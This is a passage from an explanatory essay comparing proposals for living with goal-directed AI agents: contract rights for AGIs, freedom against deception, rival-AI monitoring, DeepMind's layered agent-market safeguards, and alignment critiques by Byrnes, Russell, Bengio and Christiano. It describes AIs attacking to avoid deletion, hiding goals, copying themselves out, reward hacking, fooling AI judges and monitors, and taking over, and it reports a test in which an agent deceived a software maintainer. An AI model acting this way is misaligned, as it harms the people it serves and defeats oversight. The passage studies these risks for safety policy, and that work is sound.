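The result depends on the payoffs. Salib and Goldstein assume that the winner takes whatever survives, that fighting destroys part of it, and that each side does better by attacking than by being attacked. They acknowledge that other games might fit. For example, if an AGI needed people to run power stations, attacking alone might leave it worse off than peace, so it would have no reason to attack unless it expected people to. They chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest case to solve. This makes the model a good test of a remedy but weak evidence that war is the likely default.

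In the model, threatening the AGI with punishment wouldn't help, because an AGI that already expects deletion has nothing more to lose. A right not to be deleted is more promising but fragile. Salib and Goldstein imagine a law that bans deletion but still lets owners keep an AGI at work on their own projects. People can then exploit the AGI instead of destroying it, and the AGI can obey. Suppose obedience leaves the AGI with *t* and people with 5,000 − *t*. The AGI obeys only if *t* is above the 1,000 it would get by fighting. People prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone only if 5,000 − *t* is above 3,000. Any *t* between 1,000 and 2,000 satisfies both conditions, and Salib and Goldstein use 1,500.

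But if a lone attack yields 3,999 instead of 5,000, *t* has to be above 1,000 and below 999, which is impossible. Even when the arrangement works, an AGI gains most by attacking people who leave it alone, so people who became kinder to AGIs would be in more danger. The promise is also hard to believe, because everything the right gives to AGIs comes out of people's share, and people could later withdraw the right.

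### How contracts are supposed to change the game

Salib and Goldstein propose letting AGIs make contracts, own property and sue for damages. They point out that the law already gives these rights to corporations, which also aren't human and have their own goals.

Suppose a buyer values some goods at 6 and agrees to pay 3 for them, so buyer and seller each end up with 3. Without a court, either could cheat, and they face a prisoner's dilemma. With a court, the cheated party sues and recovers what it is owed, but in the paper's figures, legal costs leave each side with 2. Both keep the bargain because 3 is more than 2.

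A contract between people and an AGI not to destroy each other would be useless, because a breach might leave no court to enforce it. But a court can enforce small bargains. An AGI might design a vaccine in return for computing time, then do another job for more. It would acquire resources gradually by trade, and people would gain from each exchange.

One trade yields 3 and a successful attack yields 5,000, so the argument depends on how many trades the parties expect. Salib and Goldstein calculate that each side has earned more than 5,000 after 1,667 trades. They leave out discounting, which they say would generally just increase the number of trades needed.

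Discounting can do more damage than that. With a discount factor δ, a trade of 3 in every round forever is worth 3/(1 − δ), which reaches 5,000 only if

δ ≥ 1 − 3/5,000 = 0.9994.

With a discount factor of 0.9995, trading becomes worth more than attacking after 3,583 rounds. With a discount factor of 0.999, even trading forever is worth only 3,000, which is less than the attack. A one-in-a-thousand chance per round that a legislature repeals AGIs' rights, and so ends the trade, would have the same effect as a discount factor of 0.999.

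This condition is easier to meet when the parties trade often. With one trade a day, a factor of 0.9994 per trade compounds to about 0.80 a year, so even a fairly impatient AGI would meet it, but hardly anyone would with only one trade a year. Rapid trade between software agents and people therefore helps the proposal, while uncertainty about the law hurts it. The model also fixes the payoff from attacking at 5,000, although trade makes both sides richer and could give each of them more to steal.

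Even when trade is worth more than an attack, peace isn't guaranteed. Salib and Goldstein describe the resulting game as a stag hunt, in which mutual trade and mutual attack are both equilibria. An AGI that expects people to attack should still attack first. Suppose long-run trade is worth *V* to each side, and one side thinks the other will keep trading with probability *p*. Trading then has an expected value of *pV*, since a trader who is attacked gets nothing. Attacking has an expected value of 5,000*p* + 1,000(1 − *p*). Trading is better when

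*p* > 1,000/(*V* − 4,000).

If the two sides expect exactly 1,667 trades, *V* is 5,001, and each would have to be 99.9% sure of the other. If they expect 2,000 trades, a little over 50% is enough, and if they expect 10,000, less than 4% is. Contract rights therefore make peace much more likely if both sides expect a long and valuable relationship, but do little otherwise. The paper also suggests that passing the law would itself help, by showing AGIs that people intend to cooperate.

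Some evidence from studies of people suggests that trade promotes peace. Research on Indian cities found less religious conflict today in those with a long history of trade between Hindus and Muslims. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. These findings may not carry over to AI agents, because the studies involved only humans, and none of the groups could hope to take over the world by winning a conflict.

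Salib and Goldstein propose limited rights for AGIs. An AGI needs property rights, or its owner could confiscate its wages. It also needs the right to sue for damage, or others could get good terms by threatening to destroy it. But Salib and Goldstein would not grant rights to privacy, self-improvement or reproduction, because an AGI that could secretly enlarge or copy itself might soon have no need to cooperate. They leave open whether AGIs should vote, and note that courts enforce the contracts of foreign companies that have no political rights.

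They would also give AGIs duties. A law might require AGIs to record what they use their computing power for, cooperate with monitoring and give regulators copies of their weights. Once an AGI has property, a court can fine it or bar it from certain trades. They think penalties should depend on how far an offence moves an AGI toward uncontrollable power, even if the offence has harmed nobody yet. They concede that none of this would restrain an AGI that could defeat humans with little loss to itself and had no use for human work.

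Under their proposal, legislatures would decide which rights AIs get and courts would enforce them, which answers one question that Sutton leaves open. The proposal is less helpful about his society of many different agents, because the model treats all AGIs as one player. Part of their defense of this is that the first AGI may consist of copies with identical goals. If there are many AGIs with different goals, most might prefer to trade while one saw a chance to attack, and people might then revoke the rights of all of them.

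### Freedom as a remedy for deception

The AI researcher Matthew Barnett recommends similar rights, but he is mainly concerned with deception by weaker systems. In *Consider granting AIs freedom*, Barnett (2024) expects AIs with their own goals to appear soon. He thinks they will at first be too weak to seize power, and that their owners will be able to modify or shut them down at any time. Such an AI has a reason to pretend that it shares its owner's goals. It might also copy itself to computers its owner doesn't control, or try to persuade people to free it.

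If the law let AIs pursue their goals openly, they would have less reason to hide them. In the discussion below the essay, Barnett gives the example of an AI of roughly human ability that wants as many paperclips as possible. If it stole them, it could be deactivated and get no more. If it could own property, it would do better to earn money and buy them. People would then also know what it wanted and could monitor it more easily.

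Barnett thinks the policy would cost little if AIs turned out to share human goals, since they could give their income back to people. This overlooks the companies that pay for training. A firm that spent billions on an AI would want to recover the money before the AI was free to leave, perhaps through a debt that the AI had to work off. The firm and the AI would find it hard to agree on fair terms.

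*Consider granting AIs freedom* argues that rights for AIs can complement control, not that they should replace it. Barnett would not give every right to any AI that asked. A sequel, *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy* (Barnett, 2025), adds that autonomy for AIs has moral value apart from its practical benefit to people.

One commenter objected that rights only move the line between what AIs may and may not do. An AI that wants paperclips will get more of them if it can own property, but might get more still if it can also secretly start a pandemic. Wherever the line is, an AI that would gain by crossing it will look for a way to do so unnoticed. The commenter thought that people seldom look so hard because almost all of them badly want to fit in, and saw no reason to expect AIs to want the same.

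In the commenter's example, an AI could expect to double its wealth if a disease killed its incompetent human partners, and it has a 40% chance of being caught if it releases one. If it loses everything when caught, releasing the disease gives it 0.6 × 2 = 1.2 times its present wealth on average, so it goes ahead. A harsher sentence wouldn't deter it, because it can't lose more than everything. Investigators would have to catch more than half of such crimes.

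Barnett replied that people also have different preferences and mostly live in peace, and that this depends on the social structures around them. He cited the political scientist James Fearon, who argued in 1995 that rational parties go to war because bargaining fails, and that different values alone don't explain it. In the commenter's example, however, a bargain would mean paying the AI not to release the disease, which is extortion, and the AI could soon return with a higher demand. Barnett's argument is more convincing for ordinary theft, where honest trade is a good alternative. But the commenter is right that property rights don't remove the motive for rare crimes with a large payoff, so deterrence depends mainly on how likely the AI is to be caught.

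### Rivals who watch each other

Human investigators may not be able to follow what very capable AIs are doing, so the physicist and science-fiction writer David Brin would have other AIs investigate them. He compares this to hiring a clever lawyer to face a clever and hostile one in a lawsuit. In 2023 he suggested giving each AI a registered identity tied to a particular piece of hardware, so that others could refuse to do business with unregistered AIs. He would also reward AIs that expose other AIs' misdeeds.

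Mark Miller, Christine Peterson and Allison Duettmann take a related approach in their 2022 book *Gaming the Future*. They want a civilization of people and AIs that cooperate voluntarily, with checks and balances like those of a constitution. A constitution can work without perfectly honest officials if it divides power so that officials restrain one another. Miller, a computer scientist, is known for work on secure software that follows a similar principle. Each program gets only the access it needs for its task, which limits the damage a faulty or malicious program can do to the rest of the system.

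Rewarding AIs for reporting each other's offences helps with a problem Sutton hasn't solved: how a government could punish an agent more capable than itself. No single enforcer has to be stronger than the offender, as long as the other agents together are stronger. But the method fails if one AI becomes more capable than all the others combined, or if rival AIs profit more from siding with each other than from reporting offences. It also can't rely on rivalry alone, because someone has to keep Brin's register and pay the rewards. Whoever does so can decide which AIs take part in the economy.

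### General intelligence as a network

The most detailed plans for a society of AI agents come from Google DeepMind. *Distributional AGI Safety* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) starts from the hypothesis that general ability may first appear in a network of agents, each of which lacks some of the necessary skills. The paper calls this a patchwork AGI. Developers usually imagine AGI as one system that can do everything a person can, and most safety methods are designed to test and correct a single system.

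A group of AI agents could produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone. A coordinating agent asks a second agent to search for market news and company filings. A third extracts revenue and income figures from the filings, and a fourth writes and runs code to find trends. The coordinator then combines the results. A network with enough agents, covering enough kinds of work, might be able to do anything a person can, even though no single agent could.

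The main argument for expecting this is economic. The best general model is too expensive for most jobs, so customers buy cheaper or more specialized ones, and software sends each task to a suitable agent. Agents can also exchange information very fast, and shared standards such as the Model Context Protocol and Agent2Agent make it easier to connect them with tools and with each other. The less these connections cost, the faster the change will happen. If they cost almost nothing, the network could grow faster than anyone can build safeguards for it.

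The paper also argues from the weaknesses of individual models, but that part is now out of date. It reports that most models couldn't complete software tasks that take a person longer than about three hours, whereas current agents often finish work that would take a skilled person a day or more. A single general system is therefore more plausible than it was in 2025. The argument from cost still holds, because a company has no reason to pay for the most capable model to sort its invoices.

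Tomašev and colleagues share Sutton's expectation of many specialized minds, but while he sees a diverse society of agents as a source of safety, they think the network may itself become a powerful agent with aims that none of its members has, as a corporation can have aims its employees don't share. This could happen gradually, perhaps with no clear moment when it occurs, or suddenly, when someone introduces a better program for distributing tasks. They suggest watching for groups of agents that regularly solve problems beyond any member's ability, and for clusters whose connections become dense and permanent. People could belong to such a network too. If it set its own objectives and hired experts only for narrow jobs, Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a weaker form of patchwork AGI.

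### Separating the agents' economy from the human one

A companion paper, *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025), describes the markets in which such agents would deal with each other. It uses the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets for AI agents. Such an economy can arise by design or by accident, and it can be more or less permeable, depending on how much it and the human economy affect each other.

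The authors believe the world is heading for an unplanned and highly permeable agent economy, in which agents take part in existing markets. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of 2010, when automated trading programs are thought to have triggered a sudden collapse in share prices. Future agents will be far more complicated than those programs and may be active in every kind of business. Sealing off the agent economy would contain a crash but make the economy useless, since agents create value for people only by affecting the world outside it. The practical choice is therefore how many openings to allow and how to guard them.

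One possible barrier is a separate currency for agents. A collapse in that currency would do less direct harm to people's savings, and human supervisors could watch the points where agents exchange it for ordinary money. But no company can decide alone how closely the whole agent economy is connected to the human one. If most firms connect their agents directly to their bank accounts, one cautious firm's separate currency protects very little. People therefore have to coordinate on sealing off agents before the sandbox can help solve coordination problems among AIs.

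In one example, two people's assistants want the same holiday accommodation for the same date. One person cares most about being near the beach, the other about public transport. The assistants bid, and the one that gives way receives agent currency from the other, which it can spend on something its user wants more. Both users can gain, like the owners of the red and blue caps, and no authority has to decide whose holiday matters more.

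The benefits of trade between agents may be unequal, though. In early research, more capable assistants negotiated better deals for their users. Agents can negotiate far more often than people can, so a small advantage in each deal could add up to a large difference in wealth between the people they represent, even if the trade is voluntary and works well.

### Four layers of rules

*Distributional AGI Safety* adds rules and enforcement to this market. It proposes four layers of safeguards because any one safeguard may fail. The layers back each other up only if they tend to fail for different reasons.

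The design of the market comes first. Each agent has a permanent identity linked to a legal owner. Agents earn reputations and lose access if they break trust. The market also taxes harm to others. For example, an agent that fills a shared database with text that is 95% redundant pays a high fee because it makes searches slower and less accurate for everyone. When activity becomes dangerously fast or concentrated, automatic circuit breakers raise costs, slow particular agents or pause the whole market.

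Each agent must also meet safety standards before entering the market. It has to resist manipulation, run inside its own restricted environment and stop when an authorized overseer tells it to. Its developers must also align it, so the market supplements alignment. Safety checks make an agent slower and more expensive, which means careless competitors could undercut it. The proposed remedy is to certify safe agents so that they can charge higher prices. That works only if customers value the certificate or it is required to enter the market.

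The third layer is monitoring by software and by trained people with the power to intervene. Agents may learn to stay just below a known limit, so the proposal calls for keeping some of the measures secret, as auditors do. It also calls for hiring attackers to test the market and giving investigators tools to reconstruct accidents.

Outside the market, states would decide who is liable for damage and coordinate their rules internationally. Insurers could charge risky agents more or refuse to cover them. The proposal also includes measures against any agent, owner or group that accumulates too much power, including taxes on excessive computing resources.

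The authors acknowledge that many of these measures don't yet exist in finished form. Their list is a research plan, and there is no record yet of a complete market of this kind surviving an attack by capable agents.

### One transaction

The financial report shows how the parts are meant to fit together. Suppose the coordinating agent (the coordinator) wants to hire the agent that analyses trends (the analyst).

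1. Both register before they trade. The market's directory records their identities and owners. The analyst registers its role, and the market gives it access only to the tools and data that the role requires.
2. The coordinator compares analysts by price, reputation and safety certificate, and chooses one.
3. They agree on a smart contract, a program that releases payment when the work meets set conditions. The contract states the fee, the computing power the analyst may use and the data it must not touch. Because mistakes in the report could be costly, the analyst also deposits a bond.
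4. The analyst works in its own restricted environment. Outside information reaches it through approved channels, where filters look for hidden instructions that might hijack it. A tamper-resistant ledger records its main decisions.
5. An ordinary program can check the computing limit but can't tell whether the analysis is good. A separate AI judge compares the work with the contract and returns a pass or a fail.
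6. If the work passes, the analyst receives its fee and its bond. If it fails, the contract withholds the fee and alerts the overseers. If an independent AI overseer finds malice or negligence, the bond goes to the injured party or an insurance pool, and the analyst may lose its right to trade.
7. A person checks the report before anyone uses it for a consequential decision outside the market.

A bond allows a less reliable judge to deter fake work. In a hypothetical example, the fee is 100, honest work costs the analyst 60 and fake work costs 5. Honest work then earns the analyst 40, while fake work earns 95 if the judge misses it and loses 5 if the judge catches it. Without a bond, faking is more profitable than honest work unless the judge catches at least 55% of fakes. If the analyst also forfeits a bond of 150 when caught, that threshold falls to 22%, because 95 − 250 × 0.22 = 40.

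However, a large bond makes false accusations more costly. If an honest analyst loses its fee and its bond whenever the market wrongly condemns it, an error rate of 16% wipes out its profit of 40. Honest agents would then leave, and the agents left would be those best at fooling the judge. A higher penalty can make up for weak detection only if the market rarely punishes honest agents.

The judge is also an obvious target, since an agent that can manipulate it doesn't need to do good work. Tomašev and colleagues want independent bodies to supply the judges and test them strictly. They also doubt that human checks will be enough, because a capable network could flood the reviewers with requests or mislead them. The last step of the transaction therefore gets harder to carry out as the number of reports grows, and the system is designed for a busy economy that would produce many of them.

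### Who enforces the rules

The proposals agree that AIs with different goals need rules, but they give the work of enforcement to different parties.

| Proposal | Who sets the rules | Who catches offenders | What an offender can lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hanson | Lawmakers, through a law that people and robots share | Not specified | Not specified |
| Salib and Goldstein | Legislatures and courts | Regulators, and injured parties who sue | Money and permission to trade |
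| Barnett | The legal system, alongside technical controls | Not specified | Freedom to operate |
| Brin | Whoever runs the register and rewards | Rival AIs | The business of other agents |
| Tomašev and colleagues | Market operators, standards bodies and states | Automated monitors, AI judges and human overseers | Bond, reputation, identity and permission to run |

Hanson comes closest to Sutton, since he wants to leave robots' goals alone and says least about supervising them. Salib and Goldstein would let an AGI keep goals that its makers dislike, but they would restrict how it grows and require it to open its records to regulators. The DeepMind market has more controls. Two of them, aligning every agent and limiting computing resources, are on Sutton's list of bad controls. It also includes off switches and human overseers who can halt trade.

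Sutton could accept many of the other rules without contradicting himself, since identity registers and bonds don't set an agent's goals. The power to enforce rules could also be spread beyond a single government. Tomašev and colleagues mention a plan for "regulatory markets", in which licensed private auditors and insurers compete to check that agents meet public safety goals. A public authority would still have to set the goals and license the auditors.

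Some functions are harder to divide. A register of identities is of little use if a banned agent can sign up with another register, and a circuit breaker has to stop trade everywhere at once. Tomašev and colleagues accept that their market needs some central enforcement, and warn that powerful people or the patchwork AGI could capture it. Whoever captured it could disable the safeguards or use them against others, for instance by revoking the identities of competing agents to shut them out of the economy.

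## The case for shaping AI goals and keeping human oversight

Many alignment researchers think courts, bonds and registers aren't enough, because they give an AI reasons to cooperate without changing its goals. An agent that cooperates only for its own benefit will stop when it no longer benefits, and no set of rules can make cooperation the better choice every time. Rules also can't make an agent care what happens to people. That concern has to come from its goals, and nobody yet knows how to put it there reliably, because an agent that learns from rewards may end up pursuing a goal its designers never intended. These researchers want to solve the problem while agents are still weak enough for people to correct or switch off.

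### Cooperation that lasts only while it pays

In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes (2025) considers an agent that serves its own interests best by cooperating in 95% of situations. He says people tend to assume, mistakenly, that it would also cooperate in the other 5%. If each new situation has an independent 5% chance of making betrayal worthwhile, the agent will more likely than not encounter such a situation within the first 14, and almost certainly within the first 100.

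A selfish AI agent's record wouldn't reveal its selfishness if honesty had always served its interests, because an agent that cares about people would have acted the same way. Someone who began by thinking the two kinds of agent equally likely should still think so after watching a thousand honest trades, if honesty was the profitable choice in all of them.

An agent that does care would behave differently in the remaining cases. Suppose an agent plays a single round of the prisoner's dilemma with the payoffs used earlier, and adds to its own payoff a fraction *w* of its partner's. Against a cooperator it gets 3 + 3*w* by cooperating and 5 by defecting, so it cooperates if *w* is at least 2/3. Against a defector it gets 5*w* by cooperating and 1 + *w* by defecting, so it cooperates if *w* is at least 1/4. An agent that values its partner's payoff at two thirds of its own therefore cooperates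 whatever its partner does, even if the two never meet again and no court would punish defection.

Concern and punishment can partly replace each other. A court that catches one cheat in ten has to impose a fine of 20 points to deter a selfish agent from cheating a cooperator. If the agent's *w* is 0.5, a fine of 5 is enough. As the chance of catching a cheat falls toward zero, the fine needed to deter a selfish agent grows without limit, but an agent with *w* above 2/3 needs no fine.

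Human institutions work with a similar mixture. Byrnes estimates that more than 95% of people have innate social drives that make them value kindness and fitting in for their own sake. He accepts that the threat of prison can restrain some of the rest. However, that threat depends on police officers, witnesses and jurors, most of whom have these social drives, and a society of purely selfish agents would have only selfish agents to fill those roles.

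### Byrnes's reply to Silver and Sutton

Byrnes was responding to a 2025 book chapter by Sutton and David Silver, a reinforcement learning researcher at DeepMind known for the Go program AlphaGo. They predicted that agents would gain superhuman abilities mainly by learning from their own experience, and sketched a way for users to steer these agents. A user might ask for help getting fitter, and a neural network would turn that request into a reward based on heart rate, sleep and steps. If the user asked to learn Spanish, the reward could depend on exam results. Users would also say how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust the reward accordingly.

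Byrnes agrees that the most powerful AI will probably learn this way, but he thinks the plan for steering it would fail. Programmers can reward only what they can measure, which is rarely exactly what they want. In the boat-racing game Coast Runners, an agent scored points by spinning in circles when its programmers wanted it to follow the course. A fitness agent could raise the user's step count by attaching the tracker to a paint shaker or, if it had the power, by forcing the user to exercise. An agent given five years to produce a good Spanish exam result might gather money from all over the world in case it was useful, and then bribe the examiner.

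Silver suggested in a podcast that human feedback would prevent such disasters, because an AI that started to cover the world in paperclips would notice people's distress and change course. Byrnes objects that an agent whose reward depends on signs of happiness can also increase its reward by forcing people to show those signs, or by altering the people. He also thinks that letting the network adjust the reward doesn't help. In his example, the network chooses weights for 100 different measurements, and a cleverer way of choosing them wouldn't help if every possible combination rewards something dangerous.

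A second problem arises even if the reward is right. Agents of this kind judge a plan by a learned estimate of its value, and the reward corrects that estimate only after they act, so the two can differ about anything new. Byrnes gives the example of a person whose learned values lead them to refuse an addictive drug, even though their brain's reward system would respond well to it. Some people with an addiction even change their own reward by taking medicine that stops the drug from being rewarding. If an AI changed its own reward in a similar way, its programmers might object.

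Programmers currently deal with both problems by trial and error: they train an agent, watch it, switch it off if it misbehaves, and change the reward. Byrnes expects this to work for some time and earn companies a great deal of money, but to fail once an agent can anticipate its programmers' intervention and plan around it like any other obstacle.

### Why human experience misleads

These dangers would matter less if an agent came to care about people by living among them. Byrnes explains why it wouldn't, using the example of Ahmed standing in a queue. An observer learns that Ahmed wants ice cream, that he gets it after a few minutes, and that the queue bothers nobody. These facts about the world give the observer a reason to join the queue only if the observer already wants ice cream.

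Most people also feel a slight pull to do what others do, especially others they admire. Byrnes thinks this feeling is part of the reward system that evolution gave humans, and that people mistake it for a consequence of intelligence because they are so used to it. An agent without it could understand Ahmed perfectly and still not care about him, just as a hunter can understand a deer. More contact with people would teach the agent to predict them better, and possibly to fake concern.

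Today's language models are a partial exception. They first learn to predict human text, so they pick up much of the behavior of people who do have social instincts. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026), Byrnes argues that this protection won't last. An AI can achieve difficult things by imitating people or by searching for actions that bring about a desired result. He thinks imitation can't take an AI far beyond what people already know, so superintelligence (ASI) will have to come from search. Unless programmers find a way to prevent it, searching for results turns "it's bad to lie" into "it's bad to get caught lying".

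That division is already blurring, because developers train language models with more and more reinforcement learning. Such a model might keep its humanlike habits as it learns to search for results, or it might lose them. Byrnes's theory isn't enough to tell which. His argument is more convincing for the agents Sutton wants, which would learn almost everything from reward.

Byrnes may also underrate how much of human decency is learned. Children aren't born respecting contracts or title deeds. Societies adopted these because they worked, and people later came to feel bound by them. AI agents facing similar problems could develop similar habits. But children who learn to keep promises usually also want other people's approval, and it isn't clear that agents without that desire would keep their promises when strongly tempted to break them.

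In a talk that Byrnes quotes, Sutton complained that people already worry about AIs which "don't even exist yet", and suggested that the fear comes from those people and not from the machines. Byrnes replies that Sutton himself predicts future AIs' abilities from their algorithms, and can predict their motives the same way. He points out that Europeans could have traded with Native Americans to the benefit of both, but many found it more profitable to kill or enslave them and take what they had. Native Americans would have been right to worry about the newcomers in advance. Byrnes wants AIs to regard people the way working-age adults regard their pets and feeble retired parents, whom they could profit by killing but don't, because they like having them around.

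Byrnes works full time on how to make an AI care about people, and he writes that neither he nor anyone else has a good plan. He thinks a solution probably exists, since human brains combine ability with compassion. His critique therefore undercuts the confidence of alignment researchers as well as Sutton's, but it also answers one of Sutton's fears. Byrnes thinks Sutton sees only two options, building superintelligence as fast as possible or preventing it forever through a global dictatorship. Working out how to make an AI care about people is a third option that doesn't require a dictatorship.

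### Machines that are unsure what people want

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, argues against giving machines fixed objectives. In *AI: What If We Succeed?*, a talk from about 2024, he compared such objectives to the wish of King Midas. An AI with the sole objective of preventing climate change might do so by eliminating the people who cause it. Russell considers human control essential, and proposes machines that serve people's interests but are explicitly uncertain what those interests are. He calls the resulting problem an assistance game, which has at least one person and one machine as players.

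Uncertainty gives such a machine a reason to accept an off switch. Suppose it is considering an action that has an 80% chance of gaining its user 10 points and a 20% chance of losing the user 20. Going ahead is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average, and switching itself off is worth 0. If the machine lets the user decide, and the user always decides correctly, the action goes ahead only when it would help. That is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8 points on average, so the machine does best by leaving the switch to the user.

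If the user decides wrongly with probability *e*, deferring is worth 8(1 − *e*) − 4*e*, or 8 − 12*e*. This is better than going ahead if *e* is below one third. But if the machine becomes 99% sure that the action is good, deferring is better only if the user errs less than about 2% of the time. A machine that knows people very well, or wrongly believes it does, therefore has less reason to let them overrule it. Russell lists human irrationality among the problems still to solve, along with the possibility that machines could satisfy people's preferences by manipulating them.

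The calculation also assumes that the machine's goal is the user's good. An agent pursuing only profit would prevent the user from switching it off if it could. Russell's proposal therefore works by shaping the machine's goals, which then lead it to accept oversight.

Byrnes finds language models' imitation of people mildly reassuring, but Russell calls it a fundamental mistake, because a system that imitates people is likely to acquire human goals and pursue them for itself. He points to AI systems that have tried to persuade people to marry them.

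Russell also suspects that many machines trying to help people in this way would cooperate with each other and face no prisoner's dilemma, but he says nobody has proved it. If he is right, aligned goals would produce the cooperation that Sutton hopes to get from agents with different goals. In Conitzer's example, two suppliers undercut each other to zero over a small bonus. Even a little selfishness can prevent such cooperation, so the machines' goals would have to match closely.

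Russell's form of control doesn't always need a central authority either. He suggests that computer chips could run only programs that come with a mathematical proof of their safety. Each chip would check the proof itself, so no office would have to issue certificates. People would still have to agree on what the proof must show, and get manufacturers to build the check into their chips.

### An AI without goals of its own

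Yoshua Bengio wants the core of an AI system to have no goals. His nonprofit, LawZero, is working on what he calls Scientist AI, which would estimate what is true and wouldn't try to please or persuade anyone. Current systems learn to say what a person would say or rate highly, whereas a Scientist AI would learn to assign probabilities to statements. In an April 2026 interview with the podcast host Robert Wiblin, Bengio agreed that it would resemble a weather model, which predicts rain but has no preference about whether it rains. Goldman (2026), in *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*, reports that work on Scientist AI has made Bengio more optimistic "by a big margin".

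Customers mostly want AI that acts, so Bengio has extended the design to choose actions. A program can ask the predictor how likely each possible action is to achieve the user's goal, and how likely it is to meet a safety goal, then use both probabilities to choose. For example, one action might have a 90% chance of success and a 5% chance of serious harm, and another a 70% chance of success and a 0.1% chance of harm. A program that rules out anything with more than a 1% chance of harm would pick the second. The predictor has no goals that depend on the choice, but someone has to decide what counts as harm and set the 1% limit.

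Bengio says his mathematical work shows that such a system would be extremely unlikely to do something bad on its own. The guarantee depends on conditions that developers would have to meet in training, and critics doubt it would hold up as well in practice. They also fear the system will come too late. LawZero had raised about $35 million by April 2026, while training a frontier-scale model this way would cost billions.

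The guarantee doesn't cover people who misuse the system, a risk on which Bengio sounds much like Sutton. He told Wiblin that a small group using AI to build a worldwide dictatorship is probably now a likelier catastrophe than accidental loss of control. He wants the power to control very strong AI spread widely, beyond one or two companies or governments. But he would do this through treaties in which countries promise to develop AI safely, share its benefits, and not use it to dominate others. Sutton's choice between central control and free agents leaves out Bengio's position, which is that people should keep control of AI and share that control widely.

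### Christiano's warning

How urgent this is depends on how soon AI could escape correction. Paul Christiano, who led alignment research at OpenAI and recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, gave the annual Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026. Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, reports that he opened by saying there is a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and called this his most important sentence. By takeover he meant that AI systems with goals of their own would run the world, and a president who wanted to stop them would be as helpless as a private citizen facing the US military. He put the chance at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible.

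A few days later, in Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Christiano put the risk for the next year nearer 10% than 1%, and considerably higher if developers take no precautions that slow them down. According to Patel, he also thinks no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control a superintelligence. These estimates are one expert's judgment, and nobody can check them against past takeovers, but he helped invent a standard method of shaping AI behavior, training language models on people's ratings of their answers.

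Christiano and his host, Geoffrey Hinton, say this method is not a cure. They object that it rewards a system for scoring well, which is different from wanting to help (Field, 2026, *'Sock puppets'*). Christiano's example was a test by the UK's AI Security Institute earlier in 2026, in which an agent running Anthropic's model Claude posted malicious code to complete its task and then deceived the person who maintained the software. The model had learned from human text and human ratings but still treated a person as an obstacle. This weakens Byrnes's reassurance about language models, though one incident is little evidence of how common such behavior is.

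Hinton compared people overseeing a far more intelligent system to a five-year-old supervising a very tough adult, and said that nature has few examples of the less intelligent controlling the more intelligent. This gives a reason to doubt that oversight alone can work for long, and it is why this camp wants AI's goals settled before people lose the ability to change them.

Christiano also described a danger in human diversity. Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*, quotes him saying that an AI working against a government could "play off humans with conflicting goals". If officials tried to shut it down, ordinary people might not know whether the AI was out of control or the government was abusing its power. Sutton's warnings about central control, even if they were right in general, could make that confusion worse because some people would side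 with the AI.

### Whose values?

In 2025, Patel compared AIs with children in a discussion with Sutton, taking a position between Sutton's and the alignment researchers'. Patel first asked for AI values that were "robust and steerable and prosocial". When Sutton questioned whether any values are universal, Patel asked instead for honesty and a refusal to do harm. Sutton expected children to keep developing values that seem strange to their parents and grandparents.

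The comparison with children has two weak points. Parents don't normally expect to steer their children for life, so keeping an AI steerable goes beyond good parenting. And if Byrnes is right, parents succeed largely because most children are born with social instincts. He mentions psychologists who tried to teach sociopaths to care about others and only made them better at pretending.

Sutton's reply that people with imperfect and differing values live together is still a good one. The economist Bryan Caplan made a similar point on Econlib (2016). He called "not automatically nice" a flimsy reason to worry about AI, since no creature or group is automatically nice, though he found it plausible that AIs had a real chance of being dangerously "un-nice". Human coexistence, like the agent that values its partner's payoff at only two thirds of its own, shows that concern for others needn't be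 perfect, but it doesn't show that agents with no concern at all would live in peace.

Some alignment researchers also aim for less than perfect AI motivations. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, wants an AI that doesn't turn against people even when it could succeed. In *How human like do safe AI motivations need to be*, he takes seriously the worry that training will leave AIs with alien drives, but argues that a safe AI doesn't need long-term goals that people would be happy to see it pursue to the extreme. He is more confident of this for AIs of intermediate ability than for the most powerful ones.

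Someone still has to choose the values, and no method of choosing is neutral. Suppose three equally large groups disagree about what an AI should work on first. One group ranks medicine first, then climate, then poverty. Another ranks climate first, then poverty, then medicine. The last ranks poverty first, then medicine, then climate. Two thirds of people prefer medicine to climate, two thirds prefer climate to poverty, and two thirds prefer poverty to medicine, so whichever the AI works on first, a majority would prefer one of the others.

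The economist Kenneth Arrow proved that this difficulty is general. With three or more options, every way of turning individual rankings into a group ranking violates at least one of a few modest conditions, such as that no single person dictates the result. A graduate course by the computer scientist Aaron Roth, *Mathematical Foundations of AI Alignment*, applies the theorem to training on human feedback, which also has to combine the preferences of people who disagree. Developers can avoid the theorem's limits by measuring how strongly people feel and adding up the results, but then they have to decide how to compare one person's strength of feeling with another's.

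People who disagree about priorities still agree on some things, however. Byrnes points out that an AI waiting for a chance to murder its programmers is misaligned by anyone's standards, and that nobody has solved even these clear cases. Russell accepts that "safe" means different things in different cultures, so he would start with a short list of things no AI may do, such as copying itself without permission, breaking into other computers or helping terrorists build biological weapons. Developers would have to show in advance that their systems wouldn't do them. Such a list leaves most questions of value open, and people with very different goals could agree to it.

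Leaving the choice to thousands of separate builders, as Sutton might prefer, isn't neutral either. Each builder would choose a reward, and those who could afford the most computing power would have the most influence over AIs' goals. People who don't build AIs would have no say, although the results would affect them too.

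## Whether agents with different goals manage to cooperate

If thousands of builders each chose a reward for their own agents, the result would be the diverse society that Sutton wants. He expects its members, with some help from institutions, to find mutual benefit often enough to live together. They might still fail to cooperate even when all would gain from it, for reasons that are well understood, and researchers have now watched language models play many of the games used to study such failures.

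### Ten agents and a shared pool

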